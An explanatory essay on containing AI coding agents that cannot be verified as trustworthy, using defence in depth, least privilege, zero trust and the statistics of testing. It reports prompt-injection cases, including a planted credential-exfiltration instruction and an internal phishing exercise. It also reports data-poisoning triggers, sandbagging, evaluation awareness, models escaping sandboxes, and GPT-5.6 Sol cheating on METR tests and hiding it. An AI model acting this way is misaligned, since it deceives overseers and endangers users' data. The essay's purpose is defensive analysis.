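# Defence in depth for AI agents that cannot be verified as trustworthy

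## What do "defence in depth" and "untrusted" mean?

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, which are software functions it can call to do things like open a file, run a command or send a message. Defence in depth, for such agents, means using several safeguards, so that serious harm requires more than one of them to fail. The people who build the system usually also treat the agent as untrusted, which means they design the system so that its security does not depend on the agent's good behaviour. Defence in depth developed in nuclear engineering, and the practice of designing systems around untrusted programs comes from the computer security of the 1970s.

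Claude Code, for example, is a coding assistant from the AI company Anthropic. It runs on a developer's own machine and can use the files, command line and network there, according to Anthropic's May 2026 engineering post *How we contain Claude across products*. Suppose a developer asks such an assistant to fix a fault in an online shop. The assistant reads the shop's code, searches the web for an error message, edits a few lines and runs the tests. The same machine also holds a credential for the shop's customer database, which is a password, key or token that gives whoever presents it access. An agent that runs with the developer's permissions can read that credential or delete the wrong folder as easily as the developer can.

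One of the web pages might contain a planted instruction for any agent that reads it to send its user's credentials to a certain address. If the assistant follows the instruction as though its user had written it, the attacker has carried out a prompt injection. The developer can prepare for this by running the assistant in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts a program's access to files, the network and other programs. The sandbox's egress control restricts which network destinations the program can contact and what it can do there. Both are forms of containment, which are limits enforced from outside the agent on what it can reach and change. The agent's blast radius is the most damage it could still do if it failed or turned harmful.

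### Layers of protection

A safeguard, or layer, is any measure that can by itself stop or limit a harm. *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation* (2017), by Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud, three engineers at the French utility EDF, dates the deliberate stacking of layers in nuclear safety to the 1960s and early 1970s. Designers began with physical barriers between the radioactive material and the outside world. The barriers themselves needed protection, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996) recounts, so engineers surrounded them with successive levels of equipment and procedures. Early schemes had three levels. Severe accidents, above all the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, led designers to plan also for the failure of all three, and the usual number became five.

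The table lists the five levels, with a rough analogy for each from the coding assistant example.

| Level | Purpose in a reactor | Counterpart for the coding assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation, through cautious design and good construction | Training that makes the model less likely to follow planted instructions |
| 2 | Detect failures and bring abnormal operation under control | A monitor that stops a suspicious command |
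| 3 | Control the accidents that the designers planned for | A sandbox that keeps a harmful command away from the rest of the machine |
| 4 | Manage severe accidents and limit their consequences | Cancelling the agent's credentials and restoring files from a backup |
| 5 | Reduce the harm from a release, through emergency response off the site | Warning the customers whose data has leaked |

The IAEA puts prevention first because a plant becomes harder to predict once it has left normal conditions. It also holds that having several layers of defence does not justify running a plant while one of them is missing. Software developers can easily break this rule, for example by switching off the sandbox because a monitor is running, which leaves the monitor as the only layer.

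Defence in depth depends on its levels being independent. The IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024) repeats the agency's statement of the principle, which describes "consecutive and independent levels of protection" that would all have to fail before anyone was harmed. Independence is hard to achieve. A fire or an earthquake can start an accident and also disable the equipment for coping with it, and a failure in a shared control room can affect all the small reactors that use it. The 2024 document, which adapts the principle to small reactors, concludes that the concept is still valid after more than 25 years, but that in practice the levels need to be more independent and more diverse.

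The best-known picture of layered defence is the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model, which he described in the *British Medical Journal* in 2000. Each layer is a slice of cheese, and each weakness is a hole. A hazard reaches people only when the holes in all the slices line up. Reason added that the holes keep opening, closing and moving. An operator's slip may open one briefly, and a poor decision by a designer or manager may leave one open for years.

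A second slice adds little if its holes line up with those in the first, as they would if two safeguards relied on language models with the same blind spot. People find the picture reassuring because they imagine the holes as scattered at random and independently in each slice, in which case the second slice would stop most of what gets past the first. A safeguard's miss rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through. Safeguards that tend to miss the same cases show correlated failure, and together they protect less than their separate miss rates suggest.

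The picture also makes a less obvious assumption, that the hazard travels in a straight line. This is reasonable for a failing pump, but an attacker will look for a way past the next safety system, and an agent pursuing a goal may do something similar without any malice. Anthropic reports that its more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody had thought to write down. Engineers mostly worry about holes lining up by chance in a reactor, but with an agent they also have to worry that it might search for a way through them.

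### Trusted, trustworthy, untrusted

Security engineers mostly call a component trusted if its failure could break the security of the whole system, whether or not it deserves that reliance. It is trustworthy if there is good evidence that it behaves as required. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) uses "trusted" differently, for a program whose customer believes it will not leak his data, which is closer to the everyday sense of trust as an opinion about somebody. Lampson too keeps "trustworthy" for a program that really does guard against every leak, and he warns that such a program is hard to write. The danger is a component that is trusted but not trustworthy, and this situation arises easily. For example, if a developer leaves the database key where the assistant can read it, because that is convenient, the safety of the customers' records then depends on how the assistant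 behaves.

A component is untrusted if the designers have made sure that the system's security does not depend on that component behaving well. They need not think the component is malicious, or even unreliable. A bank that requires two keys to open a safe-deposit box, for example, is not accusing either keyholder of theft. Saltzer and Schroeder give this example in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 survey that computer scientists still use as a starting point. They explain that with two keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to compromise what is in the box.

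Whether an agent is trusted, in the engineering sense, therefore depends on what it can access, not on its owner's opinion of it. An assistant that holds the production key is trusted even if its owner doubts it, while the same model is untrusted if it has only a copy of the code, with no key and no network connection. Lampson similarly remarked that confinement is a constraint somebody places on a program when it runs, not a property of the program.

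### Ideas from computer security

Computer scientists faced this design problem early because customers of time-sharing services in the 1960s and 1970s ran their programs on shared machines, often using software that strangers had written.

Lampson's confinement problem is how to let a borrowed program work on private data without letting it pass the data to anyone else. He imagined a customer who gives confidential input to a service. The customer has evidence if the service computes a wrong answer, but there is generally no sign if it leaks the input. Lampson's examples of possible leaks include a temporary file that the service's owner can read, the amount on the bill, and the load that the program places on the machine, which another program can measure and decode. Total isolation would prevent all of these, but he judged it quite impractical because a useful program has to call other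 programs. A coding assistant poses the same problem because it needs both the shop's code and some contact with the outside world, and the code could leak through any point of contact.

Several of the remaining principles come from Saltzer and Schroeder, who reasoned that since no one knew how to build a system without flaws, designers should make the flaws fewer and less serious. Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task needs. The assistant fixing the shop's checkout page needs permission to write in the folder with the shop's code, but it doesn't need access to the developer's email.

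Under their principle of fail-safe defaults, the system should refuse access unless a rule permits it. Saltzer and Schroeder defend this by comparing mistakes in rules that permit access with mistakes in rules that forbid it. If the developer leaves a website off the list of those the assistant may visit, the page fails to load and somebody soon notices, but if the developer leaves one off a list of forbidden websites, everything appears to work. Finally, complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object, including during start-up and maintenance. Designers should be wary of letting the system reuse an earlier approval, because permissions may have changed since.

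In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy told a story that he described as nearly true. A company's compiler (a program that translates code) had special permission to write in its own directory so that it could store usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user asked the compiler to write debugging output and gave the name of the billing file as the destination. The user wasn't allowed to write to that file, but the compiler was, and the billing records were lost. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and the company, with no way to specify which one it was using for a given action.

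Prompt injection has the same structure. The stranger who planted the sentence on the web page cannot open the customer database, but the assistant can, and it may use its owner's authority to do what the stranger wants. Hardy preferred to make whoever requests an action supply the authority for it. Under that scheme, the user would have had to give the compiler a "capability", an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and permits writing to it, and no user had one for the billing file. The compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when somebody gave the compiler an extra permission, a detail that is especially relevant to agents.

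Zero trust applies these ideas to whole organisations. Companies used to guard the edge of their network and allow broad access to anyone inside. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), the guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, compares this to an airport, where everyone past the security checkpoint is treated as trusted. It advises making the trusted area as small as possible. Defenders should assume that an attacker is already on the network, judge each request on its merits, and grant only the access it needs. The guide covers applications and other non-human entities as well as people, so it applies to a coding assistant. Running on a company laptop does not make the assistant trusted, and access to the code store does not give it access to the customer database. The name "zero trust" is slightly misleading, because the component that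 makes and enforces these decisions must still be trusted. Subversion of the decision process is the first threat the guide lists.

### Three sources of harm

Anthropic, writing about its own products, sorts the things that could go wrong with the assistant by where they start.

- **User misuse.** The person in charge directs the agent to do something harmful, through malice or carelessness. Examples run from getting around an annoying check to running a destructive command that the user does not understand.
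- **Model misbehaviour.** The agent takes a harmful action that nobody asked for. Anthropic has seen its Claude models escape a sandbox in order to finish a task, and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test.
- **Outside attackers.** Someone reaches the agent through its tools, its files or the network. Prompt injection belongs here, and so do conventional attacks on the software that runs the agent.

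Many safeguards work against only one of these. A filter that looks for malicious requests from users won't stop an agent that misbehaves on an innocent request, and a scanner that searches web pages for planted instructions won't stop a careless user. A limit on access restricts what can happen, whatever the cause. If the database credential never enters the sandbox, nobody can extract it from there, whether the attempt begins with a user, the model or a stranger's web page.

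This matters more because the causes are hard to tell apart while an action is under way. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher sent an employee an ordinary-looking email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Among routine setup steps, the prompt included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The attacker wrote the instruction but the user gave it to the agent, so a classifier that compares the agent's actions with its user's wishes had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment work in such a case: a file boundary that keeps the credentials out of reach, and an egress control that blocks the transmission regardless of anyone's intent.

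Limiting an agent's access cannot protect the things it needs for its work. Anthropic accepts that a compromised agent could still damage the folder its user has opened to it. The assistant that fixes the online shop has to be able to change the shop's code, so it can also make that code worse. Another layer, such as a test, a reviewer or a backup, has to catch or undo the damage.

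## Why can testing not show that a capable agent is trustworthy?

Testing can provide evidence about an agent's common failures. For example, the developer of a coding assistant could give it thousands of tasks, count how often it does something harmful, and start to rely on it once the count is low enough. But rare failures need far more tests than most people expect, and tests may differ from real use in ways that change how the agent behaves.

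### How many clean trials are enough?

If each of the assistant's actions independently has a probability p of being harmful, the chance of n actions without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find how high p could still be after n harmless actions, testers usually reject any value that would have made such a run less than 5% likely. The highest value they cannot reject satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Since ln 0.05 ≈ −3 and ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p, this gives p ≈ 3/n, which is called the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

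To show that the assistant fails less than once in 10,000 actions, the tester therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 47,000. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a company whose agents take a million actions a day would still see about 100 failures a day. The acceptable rate depends on the harm each failure causes, since a hundred leaked credentials would be far worse than a hundred badly named files.

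| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Failures at that rate, with a million actions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10,000 a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100 a day |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1 a day |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1 in about three years |

By the same arithmetic, showing that any fleet would fail less than once a year on average takes about three years' worth of its actions without a failure. Developers can still test for everyday reliability this way, since thirty thousand trials is not many for software that runs unattended. But the number of trials becomes prohibitive for the most serious harms, where even one a year may be too many.

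### What engineers found in the 1990s

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. Their most frequently quoted requirement was fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that even this requirement leaves about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An aircraft also contains many critical systems, each of which adds its own risk.

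In the same year, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, calculated how long it would take to check a similar requirement by testing. Its example was a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or about one failure every ten billion hours. Testers with one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. With ten copies they would wait about 114,000 years, and with 10,000 copies, far more than anyone could afford, they would still wait 114 years.

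Testing would still take too long if programmers fixed each fault as it appeared and projected the improvement forward. Butler and Finelli made such projections using data from six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. They fitted a curve to this progress and extended it, and found that the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the target. Finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. The faults that cause the most failures show up first, so those that remain rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

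They also calculated that if a program has run for a time t₀ without failing, somebody with no prior opinion about it should put the probability that it will run for a further time t without failing at t₀/(t + t₀). After 1,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and about a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. Prior knowledge can improve these odds, but to claim a million hours after testing for a thousand, an engineer essentially has to believe the million-hour figure before the test begins.

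Other evidence, such as a developer's past record, adds only limited confidence. A company may have used the same development method successfully on n earlier products. If those products are a fair guide to the next one, and nothing else is known about the method, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 11 in 12 after ten successes. Combining such a record with a long test without failures gives more confidence than either alone, but Littlewood and Strigini found that the improvement was not dramatic.

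When Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they wrote that the failure rate at which testing stops being useful depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing somebody will pay for. They never claimed that this limit was fixed, although people often cite them as if they had. By then, cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the doubt was now whether the simulated environment was right and whether the "test oracle", the procedure that decides if an output is correct, was reliable. Both doubts are much more serious for AI agents.

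### Test tasks and real tasks

The 3/n bound is valid only if the trials are independent and represent the situations the system will meet in use. A flight controller receives readings from a known set of instruments, which engineers can at least try to simulate. A coding assistant receives whatever its user types and whatever is in the project folder or on the web that day, so nobody has a list of these situations to sample from.

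Independent trials are also hard to get. A tester who runs 100 tasks 300 times each has 30,000 trials but only 100 situations. If the agent's failures depend much more on the situation than on chance, the bound on its failure rate is closer to 3 in 100 than to 1 in 10,000.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between test results before release and what happens afterwards. It finds that test results often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice, because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real tasks. It also finds that the available techniques can reduce failure rates, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require. The report covers evidence published before December 2025, and agents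 have since become considerably more capable. Greater capability does not by itself close the gap, because developers also give more capable agents longer and more varied work, which is harder to reproduce in a test.

The tested system also keeps changing. The developer updates the model, the user connects another tool, and the company rewrites the standing instructions. Littlewood and Strigini noted that a repair can introduce a new fault and that the damage from a bad repair has no upper limit, so engineers can regain confidence only through another long period without failures. An agent whose model changes every few months may never complete such a period. Hardy's compiler would have passed every test its programmers ran before somebody gave it the extra permission that made it dangerous.

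### When an attacker chooses the inputs

A failure rate is an average over inputs. It is useful when inputs arrive more or less by chance, but an attacker who finds one input that causes a failure can send it repeatedly. If an assistant mishandles only one web page in a million, and an attacker has written that page, the low failure rate does little to protect the users whom the attacker sends there.

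Using developers' own figures for models released up to July 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that prompt injection had become less successful over time, but that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts still got through about half the time. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed only about 7% of the time. A tester who tried each attack once would then correctly report that the model resisted about 93% of them, but that figure would understate what a persistent attacker could do.

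Data poisoning is an even clearer case. Bengio and colleagues describe research in which as few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data made it misbehave in response to specific prompts. Someone who tests such a model on ordinary requests could run millions of trials without seeing a failure, because ordinary requests do not contain the trigger. An attacker who knows the trigger can use it every time. The 3/n bound would be correct for the kind of requests tested, but it would not limit how often the attack succeeds.

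### Abilities that tests miss

Before release, developers also test whether a model can do dangerous things, such as carry out a cyberattack. The result depends on elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can by giving it suitable tools, instructions and enough attempts. If the testers do this badly, they underestimate the model, and a user with better tools may then discover an ability the developer believed it lacked.

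Good elicitation requires help from the developer. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI gave METR a setup guide for its agent software and access to the model's unedited reasoning. Even with such help, a failed attempt shows only that the model failed with those tools and instructions, and it might have succeeded with others.

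A model may also deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI study this by letting a model learn that a high score on a set of questions will have an unwelcome consequence, and then looking for deliberate mistakes. For example, the model may learn that its developer will remove the ability and not release the model. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports misbehaviour in 10.8% of samples from the finished version of o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, compared with 1.7% at an earlier point in its training. Nobody had instructed the model to underperform or given it a goal of its own.

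These rates come from a situation that the researchers designed to tempt the model, so they don't show how often models sandbag in ordinary tests. They do show that a low score doesn't always mean the model lacks the ability being tested.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour. The same collaboration first reported the best-known measurement of it in September 2025. The researchers studied a stretch of o3's training in which OpenAI rewarded the model for solving difficult problems and had not yet given it any safety training. They ran the model, at different points in this stretch, through alignment tests, which are scenarios that give it an opportunity to misbehave. In one, the model gets an impossible programming task, and the researchers check whether it falsely claims to have finished.

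They then read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it answers, and counted how often it remarked that this looked like an alignment test. The rate rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests. It stayed at zero on tests of ability, so the model was not just calling everything a test. The researchers also found that these remarks had a causal effect on how often the finished o3 misbehaved.

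Suppose that an agent recognises some of its tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other trials then give evidence about how it will behave in use. If it recognises 20% of 30,000 clean trials, 24,000 remain and the upper bound rises only from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 8,000. If it recognises 99%, 300 remain and the bound is 1 in 100. A tester who does not know what share the agent recognises cannot tell which bound applies. The researchers' percentage does not supply this share, because it counts only the cases in which the model wrote down its suspicion.

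Schoen and Nitishinskaya therefore looked for a wider pattern they call metagaming, which is any reasoning about how somebody might grade or monitor the model, whether or not the model believes it is in a test. Metagaming became more common during the same stretch of training, in tests of both alignment and ability, and more recent OpenAI training runs have shown a similar increase. In one scenario it rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning does not explain that increase.

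The figures after OpenAI's alignment training are harder to interpret. In the impossible programming task, metagaming barely changed, from 62.1% to 58.3%. In another scenario, which tests whether a model will falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. The training may have succeeded, or the model may have learned to stop writing such thoughts down. The researchers could not yet tell which.

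The pattern seems to be rare in real use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal OpenAI conversations with Codex, the company's coding agent, and in about 0.03% of sampled model turns from ChatGPT. None of these cases showed that the model understood where it was running. This is somewhat reassuring for users but awkward for testers, because models reason about being graded much more in the researchers' scenarios than in ordinary work.

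The problem persists in newer models. Apollo Research saw so much explicit awareness of being tested in Anthropic's Claude 4.6 that it did not consider its tests reliable evidence of the model's alignment. METR also observed substantial reasoning about the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed until after release.

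### How long a task can GPT-5.6 Sol complete?

The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates the test oracle problem. METR's main measure of ability is the 50% time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains this as the length of task, measured by the time a human would need, that a model can complete half of the time. METR gave the model more than 100 programming tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, and recorded how consistently it finished each one.

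GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated when METR (2026) tested it. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had evaluated on the same agent software. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

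| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, and there is a case for each scoring rule. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure seems fair because the model has not shown that it can do the task as set. But the model might have been able to do the task honestly if the shortcut had not been there, so this rule can understate its ability. Counting the attempt as a success treats finding a way around the rules as an ability too, and possibly the one that matters most for security. Leaving the attempts out avoids choosing between the two, but it removed all the data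 on several of the long tasks, which were the most informative. METR did not consider any of the numbers a robust measurement.

METR still judged that the model was not far beyond its competitors and could not fully automate AI research, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI progress. This judgement is reasonable, but it rests mostly on evidence from outside the test. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve the post before publication. METR understood this as a check for confidential information and says it changed no conclusions as a result, but it advises readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

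GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and sometimes concealed what it had done. METR found it reassuring that people had caught this, because it suggested that they would also catch something worse. METR could become more worried if future models showed far fewer such faults, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. A test before release cannot distinguish a well-behaved model from one that hides its misbehaviour well. METR thinks that telling them apart would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

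### What evaluations do establish

Evaluations are still useful for showing that something can happen. If a model completes a cyberattack in a test, it can do at least that much, whatever its other scores are, and its developer can plan accordingly. Similarly, one confirmed failure disproves the claim that the system never fails in that way, and it gives the developer something to fix. Bengio and colleagues mention a study that crowd-sourced more than 60,000 successful prompt injection attacks, each of which shows a weakness in some model.

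Evaluations are also useful for comparing versions. Even if a set of attacks doesn't represent real attackers, a model that resists more of them than its predecessor has probably improved, as long as the developer didn't train it on those attacks. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it started from its earlier finding that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to create the risks it was checking for. It then confirmed that the new model was such an improvement, with a time horizon of about 2 hours and 42 minutes. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same approach in older engineering, where designers change as little as possible at each step so that the last version's record remains relevant. This approach provides weaker evidence when the changes are larger.

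Tests in more realistic settings narrow the gap between test and use, and real use is the most realistic setting. METR credits OpenAI's extensive monitoring of its internal use with revealing relevant incidents. Real traffic also provides enough data to find behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 conversations. But it reveals failures only after they happen, and it provides little evidence about situations that have not come up yet, including attacks that nobody has tried.

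Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could in principle provide a different kind of evidence. Littlewood and Strigini's analysis implies that a short test can support a strong claim only if engineers already have good scientific reasons to believe the claim. For a bridge, those reasons come from a well-tested theory of how such structures behave. A comparable understanding of how a model produces its actions would give engineers such reasons for agents, but Bengio and colleagues judge that the inner workings of models remain poorly understood.

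Researchers have some partial methods, such as reading a model's chain of thought or using probes, which are small detectors that look for signs of a particular concept in the model's internal activity. Both can expose a problem that the model's behaviour alone would not reveal. However, Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that if developers train a model until these detectors stop reporting anything, it may only have become better at avoiding them. They are using the chain of thought to check other detection methods while it is still legible enough.

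Anyone who wants to use an agent now therefore has to decide on weaker evidence than the most serious harms call for. Littlewood and Strigini described a similar choice for critical software: not to deploy it, to deploy it with limited confidence, or to set a less strict requirement, at least for the first years of use. They thought that anyone taking the last option should openly decide how much risk to accept, and not overstate the technical evidence to avoid that decision.

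## Does it follow that the agent should be treated as untrusted?

The case for treating a capable agent as untrusted has three premises and a conclusion:

1. No available test can show that the agent's chance of causing serious harm is low enough.
2. The damage the agent could do grows with its access.
3. The people who run the agent can limit that damage from outside, without knowing why it might misbehave.
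4. Therefore, they should design the system as if the agent may fail.

The premise about testing is true of rare, severe harms but not of common, mild ones. An agent that renames holiday photographs, for example, hardly needs a failure rate below 1 in 100, and testers can easily check for that rate. Better interpretability could also make the premise false one day, but Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in an October 2026 essay that engineers are still far from understanding models well enough. According to the essay, as reported in Business Today's *Satya Nadella flags 'black box' AI risks*, engineers can usually trace traditional software's behaviour to a specific piece of code, but nobody can reliably attribute a model's output to particular training data or internal parameters.

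The damage an agent can do grows with its access. A year before its May 2026 post, Anthropic would have rejected out of hand giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service. By the time of the post, such access was routine. Anthropic credits training and safeguards with steadily reducing the likelihood of a failure, but the possible damage keeps growing as capabilities and access expand. Expected harm can therefore rise even while models become better behaved. If failures become ten times rarer but each does a hundred times more damage, expected harm is ten times greater. Some kinds of access add far more to the possible damage than others. The key to the customer database may account for most of the damage the coding assistant could do, while permission to read a public manual adds almost nothing.

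Anthropic explains that training, standing instructions and classifiers shape only what a model tends to do, whereas a boundary around its environment limits what it can reach. Such a boundary can't prevent every kind of damage. An agent that advises a company on whether to buy a competitor only needs permission to write a memo, but the company could lose a lot of money by following its advice. Someone also has to foresee what an agent could do with its access, which may become harder when agents are more capable than their overseers.

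Even if all three premises are true, they don't establish the conclusion on their own, because they leave out the downsides of restricting an agent. Someone could accept all three and still reasonably leave an agent unrestricted if those downsides outweighed the harm the restrictions would prevent.

### When is containment worth its cost?

Let p be the chance that a task ends in harm, D the damage without containment and d the damage with it. The expected loss per task is p × D without containment and p × d with it. If containment costs c per task, counting the work the agent can no longer do as well as the computing and engineering, it is worth having when

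p × (D − d) > c.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coding assistant could cause $10 million of damage by leaking the shop's customer database. In a sandbox without the database key, the worst it can do is ruin some code, which would cost $10,000 to fix. The sandbox costs $100 per task, so it is worth using if p is above 100 / 9,990,000, or about 1 in 100,000. By the 3/n bound, showing that p is below this threshold would take about 300,000 clean trials.

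The bound is a cautious standard, and a company might prefer to act on its best estimate of p. After n successes, with nothing else known, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a 1/(n + 2) chance that the next task fails. This estimate falls to 1 in 100,000 only after about 100,000 successes, so a company that uses it also needs a very long record. The figures change considerably with the stakes and the cost of containment. The table shows this for other invented values, with d still at $10,000.

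| Damage without containment | Cost of containment per task | Containment is worthwhile if p is above | Clean trials needed to show that p is lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $100 | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| $10 million | $10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| $10 million | $1 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| $1 billion | $100 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |

In practice c can even be negative, since Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code cut the number of permission requests to users by 84%.

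The company could also choose not to use the agent. Anthropic points out that this has a cost too, which becomes large once agents can do work that used to require a person or a team. Suppose each task is worth $500 to the shop. Without containment, the assistant is worth using only if p is below 500 / 10,000,000, or 1 in 20,000, which would take about 60,000 clean trials to show. With containment, it is worth using if p is below (500 − 100) / 10,000, or 1 in 25, which would take only about 75 clean trials to show, a number that a tester could realistically run.

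This is close to Anthropic's reasoning. It holds that the balance strongly favours adoption as long as products can be made safe, so the engineering question is how to limit the blast radius. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion because it sells agents, but the arithmetic supports it when d is small. Anthropic did not think d was small for its Claude Mythos Preview model, and judged the model's blast radius too high for release in April 2026. It expects wider release of similarly capable models to become appropriate as defenders strengthen critical systems.

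The rule has some weaknesses. It uses averages, so a company that could not survive a $10 million loss should contain its agent even when p is below the threshold. A company that ignores its customers' losses will underestimate D. The value of p also depends on how the agent is deployed, because valuable credentials attract attackers and people may supervise an agent less closely once it is in a sandbox. Anthropic presents less supervision as a benefit of a tight boundary, which is reasonable only if the boundary is sound.

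### Assume breach

Security engineers who follow the zero-trust principle of "assume breach" design a system as though an attacker were already inside it. They still try to keep attackers out, but they also ask what an intruder could reach next, how soon anyone would notice, and how to cut the intruder off. They therefore divide the network into separate parts, keep records that an intruder cannot alter, and practise cancelling credentials.

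Nadella applied the idea to AI in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, an essay he posted on X on 10 October 2026. "We must assume a model is compromised and contain it from the start," he wrote (quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Nadella says AI models need an emergency brake*). In security, an insider is someone with legitimate access, such as an employee. Nadella treats models as insiders because, he argues, any sufficiently capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised, whether or not it is malicious (quoted in Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions*, 2026).

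NDTV Profit's *'AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats'* (2026) lists the essay's seven principles, several of which are familiar assume-breach measures. A model should not be able to grant itself permissions. Investigators should be able to reconstruct what it did from tamper-resistant records, without relying on its own account. An authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task.

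The comparison with a network breach is imperfect because defenders can evict an intruder and restore the system from a clean copy. Removing an agent also stops the work it was doing, and a fresh copy of the same model has the same faults. It is therefore better to treat a breach by an agent as a permanent possibility that the system's design has to allow for.

Nadella's essay was a personal statement and announced no company policy. Microsoft followed it on 19 October with *Securing the agentic insider*, a post by Hayete Gallot, executive vice president of Microsoft Security. "Unfortunately, frontier models, regardless of their origin, cannot be trusted," she wrote, as quoted in Business Today's *'AI models cannot be trusted'*. (Frontier models are the most capable ones.) She explained that training models to attain results often leads to reward hacking, where a model earns its reward in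 a way its trainers didn't intend. Models are also not optimised for an organisation's norms or judgement, and agents may collude without any attacker involved.

Gallot's claim is stronger than the argument requires, because she gives reasons to expect misbehaviour. The argument requires only that we lack good evidence that a model is trustworthy. She did not conclude that companies should stop using agents. Microsoft also has a commercial interest in the warning, since it announced new products for controlling agents on the same day.

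Those products include Guardian Agents, which are AI agents that supervise other agents. Windows Central asked who would supervise the Guardian Agents, and Nadella had warned against "nested black boxes", in which one opaque model monitors another. Microsoft answers that people set the policies and that the controls sit outside the model they govern. Nadim Abdo, a Microsoft vice president quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted'*, wrote, "We should not ask a model to be its own security authority." But if a Guardian Agent's mistake could by itself lead to serious harm, the Guardian Agent is trusted in the engineering sense, and the argument for containment applies to it too.

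### Relying on better training

Some developers may prefer to rely more on alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers and users intend. There is a good case for this, because training lowers p everywhere, including within the access a task needs, where containment can't help. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark for prompt injection, Claude Opus 4.7 gave in to about 0.1% of single attempts.

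Whether that is good enough depends on what the agent reads. Suppose, pessimistically, that every successful attack on the shop's assistant causes the full $10 million of damage. At a success rate of 0.1%, p stays below the threshold of 1 in 100,000 only if fewer than 1 task in 100 contains an attack. An assistant that reads only the company's own files may well meet that condition. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that agents dealing with public channels are more exposed to untrusted material. Persistent attackers also succeed more often. After 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses, the success rate was 5–6%, so each attacker who tried 100 times would cost the unprotected shop at least $500,000 on average.

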